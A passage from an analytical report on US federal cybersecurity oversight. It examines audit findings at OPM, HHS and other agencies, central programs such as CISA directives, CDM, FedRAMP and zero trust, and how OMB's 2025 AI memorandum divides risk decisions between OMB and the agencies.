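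The government later moved background investigations to the Department of Defense, which reduced what a thief could steal from OPM but did not make OPM better at security. OPM's login checks improved, however. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found that OPM consistently used strong multifactor authentication for ordinary users and administrators in fiscal 2025. OPM appears to have learned a lasting lesson here, although a central order had also pushed agencies to adopt multifactor authentication.

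OPM's program as a whole was still at level 2. Its average was 2.49, a hundredth of a point below the 2.5 that the auditors rounded up to level 3. Both levels are well below the usual threshold for an effective program. OPM's five function scores had averaged 2.2 in 2021 and 2.6 in 2022. The comparison is rough because the metrics and the scoring rule changed, but it shows no sign of steady progress.

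OPM OIG made 13 recommendations in 2025, up from four in 2024, but OPM did not necessarily have three times as many problems. Two of the 13 concern governance, which the auditors assessed separately for the first time that year. The auditors also made recommendations only where OPM had missed its own target. For example, OPM received no recommendation on repairing software flaws, where it was at level 2, because it had aimed no higher.

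A new recommendation can even follow from progress. In February 2025 the auditors closed a recommendation, made in 2023 or earlier, that OPM assess its workforce's skills. They then found that OPM had not used the results to update its training, and recommended that it do so. OPM had completed the first half of a useful task, but a count of recommendations would show one problem solved and another created.

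Other weaknesses look more like neglect. OPM's own monitoring found more than 740 controls on 35 systems that were not fully in place, but the agency had only 208 open plans to deal with weaknesses. OPM said it had decided to track only significant findings, to reduce paperwork. One system's plan to fix weak encryption had been open since fiscal 2022. Of the 55 systems the auditors examined, 19 did not meet the basic standards for recording security events that OMB had told agencies to meet by August 2022.

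The auditors also checked directly whether OPM learned from experience. They found that it consistently recorded and shared lessons from security incidents, but could not show that it did so for its continuous monitoring. OPM answered that many of its 2025 changes had come from such lessons and promised to write them down in future. Both accounts may be true, but unwritten lessons are easy to lose when employees leave, and other agencies can't use them.

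### Health and Human Services: one bureau's repairs and a department's failures

The Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS) information security program was ineffective in both 2021 and 2022, with the same score in every function each year. Fox reports in *OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective* that the department also fell short in all five functions in fiscal 2024, and that its inspector general had reached similar findings the year before.

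The inspector general made six recommendations in that 2024 review. Four were for the department to make its operating divisions, as HHS calls its bureaus, do something or confirm that their policies required it. For example, HHS was to require the divisions to manage risks from suppliers and to analyse how major changes would affect security before making them. Headquarters could not fix these problems by changing its own systems.

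HHS accepted five of the recommendations but rejected one, to finish carrying out a strategy for managing cybersecurity risk, because it believed its current strategy was sufficient. GAO had asked HHS for such a strategy in 2019 and counted the request as met in December 2021, when the department issued one. The two auditors do not necessarily contradict each other, because an agency can write a complete strategy before doing most of the work it calls for. GAO checked whether the document contained the right elements, while the inspector general wanted the department to put it into practice across its divisions.

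The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of those divisions, did much better with a long list of specific repairs, even as its parent department kept failing its own audits. GAO's 2018 review found that CDC had made significant progress but still had weaknesses to fix. By January 2021 CDC had implemented all 195 of GAO's recommendations, which is probably the clearest case of an agency repairing what auditors found.

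CDC's success is limited evidence of learning, since completing a list does not prove that the same weaknesses did not return. The success also did not visibly raise the department's scores, though limited testing in each division might have missed CDC's gains.

### Agencies that improved and what they credited

VA, OPM and HHS are among the weaker large agencies, so their records show that agencies can fail to learn, but not how often they do. Education, Homeland Security and Justice were the three departments whose ratings rose to effective in 2022. All three reached level 4 in more functions than in 2021, although the 2022 evaluations used fewer metrics.

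GAO asked officials at five agencies what had helped them. All five credited internal communication and features of their organization, such as committed leaders or a small size. Most also credited central policies within the agency. The table shows one practice from each agency and the agency's total score across the five functions (out of 25).

| Agency | A practice officials credited | 2021 | 2022 |
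|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Monthly risk meetings that include other agencies | 16 | 16 |
| Justice | A department minimum for every component | 17 | 19 |
| General Services Administration | Checks before each audit, based on recurring findings | 23 | 24 |
| National Science Foundation | Daily meetings on security and incidents | 21 | 19 |
| Small Business Administration | Common security requirements for new systems | 15 | 14 |

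Justice lets its components write their own security policies as long as the policies meet the department's minimum. It also publishes a framework that components use to write plans for handling vulnerabilities. This resembles local choice above a floor, the arrangement that often did best in the two-agency model. Justice officials said following the central policies had improved the components' security. The department's rise to an effective rating fits that account, but Justice also introduced other practices, so nobody can tell how much the minimum contributed.

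The General Services Administration (GSA) adds recurring problems to a checklist and tests for them before the auditors arrive. This is a sensible way to learn from past findings, but the checklist also follows the audit metrics, and GSA's leaders aim for the top rating, so some of its high score may come from being good at audits. Officials at GSA and the National Science Foundation said that being centralized helped them apply requirements consistently, but a department with a dozen bureaus can't easily centralize in the same way.

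GAO's method can't show that any of these practices caused better scores. It considered only agencies with a total of at least 15 in 2021 and did not interview low-scoring agencies for comparison. It drew two agencies at random from each of three size groups, then dropped one of the six after that agency's inspector general pointed out inconsistencies in what officials had said. The cutoff was not very high, since 13 of the 23 large civilian agencies met it, and three of the five agencies GAO kept had ineffective programs in 2021.

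The later scores are no more encouraging. The five agencies scored a combined 92 in both years, while the other 18 rose from 259 to 271. The five had less room to improve because their average was already higher, and the practices may have raised their scores before 2021. Still, the figures give other agencies little reason to expect quick gains from copying the practices.

### Whether good practices spread

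GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2019) provides a rough test of whether agencies learned from each other. It found that 16 of the 23 large civilian agencies lacked a complete strategy for managing cybersecurity risk. Such a strategy sets out how much risk the agency will tolerate and how officials should assess, respond to and monitor it. GAO explains that the strategy should set the boundaries for decisions such as whether to authorize a system with a known weakness.

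Seven agencies already had a complete strategy, so the others had examples to work from. Yet 15 agencies told GAO that developing one was a challenge, and 18 struggled to set and apply consistent policies and procedures. If good practices spread readily, fewer agencies should have lacked something so basic by 2019, after more than 16 years under FISMA.

GAO made 57 recommendations to the agencies, which have since implemented 54. It told 15 agencies to develop or complete a risk strategy, and all but the Department of Transportation eventually did. The National Science Foundation had done so by December 2019, ten more agencies by the end of 2021, VA and Justice in 2022, and Energy in May 2025.

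On the available evidence, the practice went from a few agencies to nearly all because an outside auditor, GAO, identified the same gap many times and each agency filled it individually. Each agency was responding to a separate GAO recommendation, and nothing in GAO's notes on their progress indicates that any of them adapted another agency's strategy, though they may have borrowed from each other without telling GAO.

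Energy tried to spread a common approach among its components by giving them a program plan they could use as a template. GAO's 2022 review found that the plan did not discuss in detail how much risk the department would accept, and neither did most of the components' plans that GAO examined. The components may have copied this omission from the template or had their own reasons for it. Energy took three more years to add the missing guidance.

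GAO also asked OMB, working with DHS, to help agencies share successful approaches to applying policies consistently, developing risk strategies and dealing with conflicts between security and operations. OMB did not say whether it agreed with this recommendation, the one most directly concerned with learning between agencies. As of March 2024 GAO had received no information about any action, and it still lists the recommendation as open. The agencies have carried out nearly all of the recommendations GAO made to them.

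OMB's cybersecurity review meetings were mainly for oversight, but they could also have let OMB tell one agency what had worked at another. GAO's *Federal Information Security* reports that OMB coordinated these meetings with 24 agencies in fiscal 2016 but with only three in fiscal 2018. Agencies still had some direct contact with each other. Energy's monthly risk meetings, for example, included staff from other agencies and covered best practices and new tools, but there is no record of whether any agency changed its methods as a result.

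### What prompted agencies to improve

Officials at all 24 large agencies, including Defense, told GAO that FISMA had made their security programs more effective, 14 to a great extent and 10 to a moderate extent. They may be right even though most of their programs failed, since security could have been worse without the law. But their answers don't show whether agencies learned from experience or only complied with the law, and officials have a reason to speak well of programs they run.

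The best-documented improvements usually followed a specific request from an outside auditor who then checked the result. CDC's repairs and the agencies' new risk strategies both happened this way. But follow-up is not sufficient. VA's auditors check every year and still repeat most of their recommendations. Writing a new strategy is easier than establishing a consistent practice across hundreds of offices. By 2024 VA, HHS and OPM had implemented all of GAO's 2019 recommendations to them, yet later audits still found serious problems at all three.

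This record poorly matches what we would expect if agencies had learned from experience. Repeat findings remained common at VA, and the record contains no documented case of agencies adopting a practice that another agency had developed because it worked. Scores rose on most of the core metrics, which is evidence of improvement but does not show what caused it.

Local choice explains only part of the failure. VA's staff missed deadlines that VA had set, and OPM missed annual tests that its own policy required for every system. These agencies could not reasonably blame a central office for choosing a standard that did not fit, but they probably would not have met the same deadlines if OMB had set them.

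## What happened when security tasks were centralized

Since 2011, central bodies have taken over parts of four security tasks that agencies used to handle mostly on their own. Agencies still do much of the work on each task, so these programs are evidence about central direction more than about full central control.

| Task | What the centre decides | What agencies still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing urgent flaws | CISA chooses the threats, the repairs and the deadlines | Find the affected systems, repair them and report back |
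| Monitoring networks | CISA chooses what data to collect and supplies tools | Run the tools, correct the data and act on it |
| Approving cloud services | FedRAMP, a program at the General Services Administration (GSA), sets the assessment process and shares the results | Decide whether to use a service and accept the risk |
| Designing network defences | OMB sets goals and dates for "zero trust" | Plan the changes, pay for them and carry them out |

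### Binding directives

In August 2016, analysts at DHS reported that hackers had tools for attacking firewalls and other devices that control traffic on a network. An intruder who takes over such a device may be able to steal data or shut down the network. On 27 September DHS issued a binding directive that gave civilian agencies 45 days to make all the repairs in the analysts' report. An agency that couldn't finish in time had to send DHS a plan that explained the delay, and then monthly updates.

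GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) describes what happened next at 12 agencies, which GAO picked at random from those spending over $30 million a year on cybersecurity. Five reported finishing on time, five sent plans and finished between April 2017 and October 2018, and two could not show that they had finished. Agencies across the government had repaired about half of the affected devices after six months. DHS reported that they had secured all of them, more than 11,000, by October 2018, almost two years late. Many devices were so old that agencies had to replace them.

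DHS never verified that result. Its process called for confirming that agencies had done the work before it closed a directive. But its scanners could not detect devices inside agencies' networks, and officials said they lacked the resources to check by hand. DHS relied on agencies' reports instead and closed the directive in March 2019. Since two of the 12 agencies GAO examined couldn't prove that they had finished, the claim that every agency had is doubtful.

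DHS could check compliance with an earlier directive, from May 2015, much more reliably because it covered systems that face the internet. DHS scanned these systems, told agencies about any critical flaws and gave them 30 days to fix each one. Before the directive, agencies had no set deadline for such repairs.

| Year starting in May | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws fixed within 30 days | 58% | 87% | 85% | 61% |
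| Median days to fix | 16 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Average days to fix | 53 | 18 | 13 | 34 |

The improvement after the first year is strong evidence for central action, because DHS measured the same task each time with its own scans. But the figures don't show how quickly agencies fixed flaws before the directive, so its full effect is unknown.

DHS blamed the fourth-year decline on a 35-day government shutdown, which sent home many of the agency employees needed to repair flaws and meet the central deadline. The lost days probably explain only part of the decline. Even if agencies were late with every flaw whose 30-day repair period overlapped with the shutdown, the share fixed on time would have fallen by about 15 percentage points, not 24, assuming new flaws appeared evenly through the year. A backlog after the shutdown could account for the rest.

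Agencies did worse when the work was harder. A 2018 directive gave them 30 days to fix major weaknesses in their most important systems. By October 2019, DHS-led assessments had found 196 such weaknesses, and agencies had missed the deadline for 160 of them. Some repairs required redesigning a network, which takes longer than a month.

DHS also fell behind on its own part of that directive. It completed only 73 of the 142 assessments due in fiscal 2019, and the program's manager said it did not have enough resources for the rest. DHS had also not yet written the guidance for assessing another 639 systems, so agencies and their contractors could not start those assessments until it did.

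Compliance with a 2017 directive on email and websites looks very high or very low depending on the measure. In May 2019 agencies were between 83% and 99% complete on each requirement, but only six of 83 agencies met every requirement on all their internet domains. The second measure is harder for large agencies to meet. One agency had 2,848 web hosts and would have failed even if 99.9% of them had complied.

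More than 50 agencies could not turn off an outdated form of encryption, as a DHS directive required, because their email suppliers did not allow it. DHS granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline. Officials at GSA, the government's central buyer, said that DHS had not consulted them about suppliers before issuing the directive. NIST officials said that DHS often contacted them only a week or two before issuing a directive and did not always use their technical comments. Earlier consultation might have revealed the email problem before agencies missed the deadline.

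GAO concluded that the directives had often been effective, although some agencies missed deadlines under four of the five it reviewed. The exception was a 2017 order to find and remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. That order required little work from most agencies, since 10 of the 12 GAO examined found no Kaspersky products on their systems.

### Deadlines that vary with risk

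In November 2021 CISA started a catalog of flaws that attackers were already exploiting and ordered agencies to fix each one by a set date, usually within two weeks for newly discovered flaws. In September 2023 CISA said that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of these flaws, on average nine days faster than other flaws. Agencies seem to have given the catalog priority, but CISA lists only flaws with a clear fix, which would be quicker to repair anyway.

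The 12 million figure also doesn't show how many repairs were late. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalize those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Poor management of updates was still CISA's most common inspection finding in fiscal 2023.

In June 2026 CISA replaced this approach with deadlines that depend on the risk in each case. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

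- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would a successful attack give them total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, while the least dangerous can wait until the next system upgrade. Tenable, a security company, reports that CISA tested the scheme on data from one large agency. There, 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and over 60% could wait.

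The new directive sets different requirements for different circumstances, rather than leaving each agency to adjust them. A central body with good information about risk does not have to treat every agency alike. The directive also rewards sensible local decisions, because an agency that takes a system off the public internet gets more time to repair it.

CISA (2026) also requires agencies to confirm their internet-facing addresses every quarter. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they fixed a flaw, because the fix does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

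CISA expects attackers' use of AI to shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. It was also responding to AI's effect on the number of flaws found, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In October 2026 CISA gave agencies only days to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). However, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, noted that the extent of successful attacks was unclear. No results yet show whether agencies meet the new deadlines more often than the old ones.

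### Shared monitoring

DHS could not verify the 2016 repairs because it could not see inside agencies' networks. Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program that DHS started in 2012, should gradually solve that problem. Its tools find the devices on an agency's network and record each one's software and settings. The program then compares these records with what is required, for example by checking whether a laptop's settings match a federal benchmark.

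Agency staff see the results on their agency's dashboard, which shows the devices that need attention, and CISA uses a federal dashboard to see patterns across agencies. If attackers start to exploit a flaw in a product, CISA can in principle look up which agencies have that product instead of asking each of them.

The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program works only if its data are right. In August 2020 GAO reported on its use at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. The agencies said that CDM had made them more aware of what was on their networks, but none had met all of its key requirements. The tools did not count hardware accurately, partly because the records lacked a unique identifier for each device. The agencies also did not consistently compare their settings with the federal benchmarks.

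Counting devices twice can make an agency look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose an agency has 1,000 laptops, of which 100 lack an important update. If 200 of the updated laptops appear twice in the data, the dashboard will show 1,200 laptops and a failure rate of about 8% instead of 10%. If the duplicates are mostly laptops without the update, the dashboard will show a failure rate above 10%. CISA can't correct these errors from the federal dashboard because it doesn't know which records are duplicates.

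The agencies were only partly to blame for the bad data. Contractors working for DHS installed the tools but did not always provide the identifiers, and agencies complained that they could not resolve problems with these contractors directly. An agency that had bought its own tools could have gone straight to the supplier. The agencies also said they lacked resources. Buying tools centrally only partly solves that problem, because someone still has to maintain them and check the results.

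The government has since asked agencies for more data. An executive order in May 2021 required them to let CISA see records of individual devices as well as summaries. An October 2022 CISA directive required agencies to search their networks automatically for devices every seven days, check those devices for flaws every 14 days, and send the results to the federal dashboard. More frequent searches should catch devices that an agency has forgotten, but they won't remove duplicates unless someone also fixes the identifiers.

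GAO's 2026 check of device inventories showed that agencies still have trouble keeping track of their equipment. This suggests that CISA still can't count on them to know everything they own. The check doesn't measure how accurate CDM is, because building controls are often harder to identify with ordinary tools than laptops are.

### Shared approval of cloud products

An agency that uses a cloud service has to judge the security of computers it doesn't own. OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies could share this work and avoid the duplication that Silvers had feared with the Citibank database.

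In the traditional process, the provider documents its safeguards and an independent assessor tests them against a common baseline. An agency official reviews the results and decides whether to authorize the service. The agency then shares the evidence through FedRAMP, so a second agency can make its own decision without repeating the tests. A 2022 law strengthened this arrangement by requiring agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

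The second agency still has to make its own decision after it receives the shared evidence. The assessment might show that a provider encrypts stored files properly, for instance, but the agency has to decide which employees can open them. It may also plan to store more sensitive information than the first agency did. A central evaluation of AI products would have the same limit.

Agencies' use of FedRAMP grew substantially during its first decade. GAO reported in December 2019 that the number of authorizations at the 24 large agencies had risen 137% in two years, from 390 in June 2017 to 926. Almost half of the agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. The increase doesn't show how much work agencies saved. They were also moving more of their systems to the cloud at the time, which would have raised the number regardless.

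Fifteen of the 24 agencies also used cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, although OMB required agencies to use the program. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. GAO found that OMB had not effectively monitored whether agencies followed its rule. As with the binding directives, the central body that set the requirement had no reliable way to tell which agencies were meeting it.

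Cost and delay gave agencies and providers a reason to avoid the program. GAO reported in January 2024 that estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Providers also had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them and getting timely answers during the process. Finding a sponsor was a particular problem for small companies, because they needed one to get the approval that would attract agencies.

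In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which allows a provider to seek approval without an agency sponsor and replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. GSA reported that by that summer FedRAMP had approved 114 services in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as in all of fiscal 2024. Much of this increase came from processing applications faster under the old process, so it is not yet evidence that the redesign works. Faster approval is also an improvement only if assessors still find the serious weaknesses.

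FedRAMP can also extend central rules to companies that CISA can't direct, and one change to FedRAMP's rules can replace many separate contract negotiations. The June 2026 directive on security updates does not apply to contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), so CISA told agencies to review their contracts instead. FedRAMP (2026) responded within a week by making its new rules on finding and reporting flaws mandatory by 7 December 2026.

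Even with a shared assessment, agencies still have to carry out security practices themselves and write and enforce sound contracts. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) found that the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration varied in how well they carried out three key cloud security practices and ensured that their contractors complied.

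### A common architecture

OMB's zero trust strategy of January 2022 affected how agencies designed their own systems more than the other programs did. Traditional networks concentrated their defences at the edge, so an intruder who got past them could often move around freely. OMB wanted continual checks instead and set goals for areas such as login security and encryption. Agencies chose their own products and wrote their own plans to meet those goals.

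Agencies had until the end of fiscal 2024 to complete the zero trust steps OMB required. Nextgov's *GAO Highlights Interoperability Challenges With Zero Trust* (2022) reported that long-established agencies would find this particularly difficult because the products they needed did not always work together. GAO also noted that a fully functional zero trust network had no widely accepted definition. OMB could set deadlines for particular steps, but agencies had no agreed way to tell when the whole transition was complete.

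In August 2026, nearly two years after the deadline, only five of 22 large civilian agencies had addressed all the federal guidance that GAO selected for *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026). Almost all 22 had a plan, but many plans left out something important, such as a full list of the people and devices that use the network. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the five as the Social Security Administration, GSA, and the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs.

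The agencies on this list had good plans, but not necessarily good security. GSA has had one of the best-rated security programs for years, while auditors at VA still repeat most of their recommendations every year. Both passed GAO's test because it mainly covered planning. GAO did not test whether an intruder could move around these agencies' networks, and it noted that the other 17 agencies were still implementing zero trust despite gaps in their plans.

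OMB also told agencies to record how far each of their most important systems had progressed on CISA's maturity scale. Bracken reports that thirteen agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was among those that had not finished. An agency that writes a common standard may be no better than others at getting its parent department to follow it.

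The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had no department-wide plan. Its officials told GAO that HHS is a large, federated agency and that they were tracking progress across its component agencies instead. HHS did use CISA's scale for this, and the approach may suit component agencies that run very different networks. But GAO asked the department to write a common plan as well, and to set out who was responsible for what. Without a common plan, headquarters may find it hard to see which component agency most needs money or help.

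### SolarWinds and the risk of shared suppliers

The attack that did most to prompt the zero trust mandate came through SolarWinds Orion, network management software that many agencies had chosen independently. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and about 18,000 customers received it. The intruders then went further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of at least nine federal agencies.

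Installing updates promptly put agencies at greater risk here than falling behind would have, though it is normally good practice. EINSTEIN, CISA's shared intrusion detection system, missed the attack because it mainly looked for known threats. Every agency that relied on it had the same weakness. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

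The central response was much faster. On 13 December CISA issued an emergency directive ordering civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion products by noon the next day. No agency had to decide for itself whether the threat justified the disruption. But the intruders had already had months to steal data and set up other ways back in.

Federal rules did not require agencies to buy Orion, and FISMA lets them choose their own products. Agencies were exposed together because they shared a supplier, and this would have happened even if each had written its own security standards. A uniform rule to encrypt data or check logins doesn't create this risk by itself, because agencies can meet it with different products.

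Central programs can still make agencies more dependent on the same suppliers. FedRAMP makes it cheaper to choose a service that another agency has already approved, and bulk purchasing has a similar effect. The more than 50 agencies that could not turn off the old encryption depended on their email suppliers in this way, though central programs may not be why they chose those suppliers.

Using more suppliers does not always make the government safer. Suppose 20 agencies each depend on one supplier, and attackers have a 5% chance of breaking into any given supplier in a year. If all 20 agencies use the same supplier, attackers have a 5% chance of reaching every agency and a 95% chance of reaching none. If the agencies use 20 different suppliers with independent risks, the expected number of agencies reached is still one, but the chance that attackers reach at least one agency rises to 64%.

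Separate suppliers are therefore better if the main danger is losing many agencies at once. A shared supplier can be better if the agencies' networks are so closely connected that a breach at one exposes the rest. A shared supplier also justifies a more thorough inspection, because 20 agencies benefit, but it is a more tempting target, so the 5% chance is unlikely to be the same in both cases.

Agencies were poorly prepared to manage this risk themselves. In December 2020, two days after CISA's order, GAO reported that none of the 23 large civilian agencies had fully adopted all seven basic practices for managing risks from technology suppliers, and that 14 had adopted none. Because agencies chose their own suppliers, they were free to avoid a common one, but most had no method for deciding when they should.

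Dropping Orion would not have stopped the whole campaign. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, said in January 2021 that about 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. The intruders also guessed passwords and exploited weaknesses in how customers had set up cloud services, so ordinary safeguards inside each agency still mattered.

### Which tasks central action improved

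Central action helped most clearly with fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems. This work is much the same at every agency, and DHS could check directly whether an agency had done it. Central orders also helped agencies respond quickly to new threats, as with Orion, because one body could decide for all of them that a threat was urgent.

The case for FedRAMP is weaker but still reasonable. Reusing an assessment should save work when two agencies need the same evidence, and agencies used the program more over time, but nobody has shown how much safer the program made those agencies. CDM helped agencies understand their networks better, but at least in 2020 it did not give CISA reliable figures for comparing agencies. Nearly every large agency wrote plans under the zero trust mandate, though there is little evidence yet of what those plans have achieved.

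These programs also help to separate the effects of local discretion from those of weak enforcement. Agencies had no say in the 30-day limit for fixing critical flaws, and DHS was monitoring them, yet they missed the limit for about 30% of the flaws that DHS found over four years. They missed the same limit for 82% of the major weaknesses in their most important systems. Old equipment, scarce staff and uncooperative suppliers can explain those failures, whereas freedom to set their own standards can't, and these obstacles would delay repairs under either kind of standard. Still, the median time to fix a critical flaw fell from 16 days to six after a year with a deadline and outside scans. Central rules seem to help most when the central body can check compliance itself and agencies have the means to comply.

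## How federal AI rules divide decisions between OMB and the agencies

OMB's AI rules leave most of the checking to the agencies. OMB defines which uses of AI need special safeguards and lists the seven safeguards, which it calls minimum practices. Agencies decide whether a particular use meets the definition, how demanding each safeguard will be and whether to accept the remaining risk.

Suppose the disability benefits agency from the earlier example wants to buy an AI tool to help decide who qualifies. The tool reads an applicant's medical records and work history and recommends approval or denial. A caseworker sees the recommendation and makes the decision.

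### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

Under OMB's M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
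- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information

The phrase "similarly significant", which some summaries use, including Langevin's, comes from the 2024 memorandum. Without "similarly", an effect could count even if it does not resemble a legal or binding one.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact:

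| Area | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services; robots, vehicles and machinery that could seriously injure people; attack or active defence that could do so; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design or testing of equipment and structures whose failure would be dangerous |
| Health | Medical functions of devices, diagnosis, treatment, and decisions about insurance and publicly insured care |
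| Security and law enforcement | Access to government facilities; police uses such as identifying suspects; biometric identification in public places; risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry; sanctions and trade controls |
| Services and jobs | Applications and continued eligibility for federal benefits and loans; terms of federal employment |
| Communication | Limits on protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |

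The list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and OMB does not define that phrase. Because of the presumption, the benefits agency doesn't have to argue about whether denying someone a disability benefit is significant, but it still has to decide how much the caseworker relies on the AI's recommendation.

OMB says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a caseworker's signature is not enough to exclude a tool from that category. OPM's August 2026 advice on hiring contains a more detailed test. According to FedScoop, OPM generally does not consider AI output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work.

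If the benefits agency borrowed this test, a caseworker who studied the medical file before reading the recommendation would probably pass, but one who had six minutes per file and almost always agreed with the tool probably would not. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that a caseworker would fail, since a careful one would also agree often with an accurate tool. The agency could learn more by inserting some wrong recommendations into practice files and counting how many the caseworkers caught, but OMB does not require such evidence.

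Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being labeled high-impact. For example, a tool's recommendation could influence which parts of a file a caseworker reads closely, even if the caseworker later writes an independent justification.

An official who decides that a use in one of the 15 categories is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The memorandum is unclear about whether agencies must also report the decision to OMB. Under its main text, chief AI officers must provide these decisions on request, but under the table of actions at the end, agencies must report them directly. Agencies must also publish a summary of each decision, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes instructions only for summaries of waivers.

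### The seven minimum practices

If the benefits agency accepts that its tool is high-impact, OMB requires all seven practices but lets the agency decide much of what they involve.

| Practice | What OMB requires | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests and risk-reduction plans that reflect expected real-world results | Test cases, measures and pass mark |
| Impact assessment | Seven topics, including purpose, data quality, effects on rights, and costs | How much evidence is enough, and when to reassess |
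| Ongoing monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, "where feasible" | How often, and which results call for action |
| Training | Periodic training specific to the tool | Content and frequency |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe when practicable | Who can intervene, and what happens if the tool fails |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Whether to adapt an existing process |
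| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, "where appropriate" | How to collect comments and use them |

If the supplier refuses to reveal the tool's code or data, OMB requires the agency to test the tool another way, for example by submitting cases and checking the answers. OMB does not say whether a tool that matches the correct outcome in, for example, 930 of 1,000 old applications is good enough.

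The type of error also matters. If 60 of the 70 errors are wrongful denials, the tool is much worse for applicants than one would expect from the overall figure. OMB doesn't tell agencies to count wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately. Two agencies could therefore run the same test on the same tool, reach opposite decisions and both comply. Agencies have to write most of an AI control themselves, whereas in security they fill in some values in controls that NIST has otherwise specified.

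*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) argues that OMB had practical reasons for writing the rules this way. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum. According to the paper, OMB needs rules specific enough to check but general enough to cover uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, far too many for OMB's one technical office to oversee, and that office is unlikely to have experts in every field. OMB therefore mostly prescribes procedures, not results. These constraints explain why OMB set no single pass mark for all AI, but it could still have told each agency to set and publish its own before testing.

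The safeguards also apply either in full or not at all. A tool just outside the definition needs none of the seven practices, whereas even a low-impact computer system must meet a baseline. Canada uses several levels instead. According to Friedler and Selbst, its departments answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines how much peer review, notice, human oversight and other protection a system needs. At the highest level, the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve the system.

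Canada's method should make classification more consistent, because the same answers always produce the same score. But safeguards can lower the score, so a department can offset one kind of risk by reducing another. The score also depends on honest answers, and officials could underestimate a tool's influence as easily when answering a questionnaire as when writing a memo.

### Who reviews the tool and who accepts the risk

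OMB's rules require the impact assessment to include comments from the agency's own independent reviewer. The agency must show these comments to the official who accepts the risk. That official must sign the assessment, but can do so even if the reviewer objects.

Suppose the reviewer finds that the 1,000 test cases included very few applicants with mental illness. The official who runs the benefits program wants to reduce a backlog, so he or she reads the reviewer's comment and signs anyway. This meets the requirement for independent review. The chief AI officer oversees compliance and could still object that the testing was inadequate, but OMB sets no minimum number or mix of test cases that would help settle the dispute.

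OMB is firmer about what happens when a practice is missing. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact tool's AI functions if the tool does not comply and has no waiver or exemption, or if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk. However, the agency itself decides whether either condition is met.

### Waivers and pilots

Under OMB's M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular tool after finding that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must base this finding on a written assessment of the tool and its setting, report the waiver to OMB and certify each year that it is still valid.

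Suppose a disaster brings a surge of disability claims, and applicants are running out of money while they wait. The chief AI officer might reasonably waive part of the testing so that the agency can use the tool sooner, while keeping applicants' right to appeal. Meeting a planned launch date would be a much weaker reason, because the agency could still pay benefits during a delay. OMB sets no limit on how long a waiver can last, so an officer could renew one every year, much as security officials can keep extending their acceptance of a known weakness.

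Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers, with the reasons, by 3 April 2026. OMB's reporting instructions require an agency to publish the number of uses with waivers and the number of practices waived for each, even if it keeps a particular use secret. If an agency follows the instructions, the public can see how often it grants waivers.

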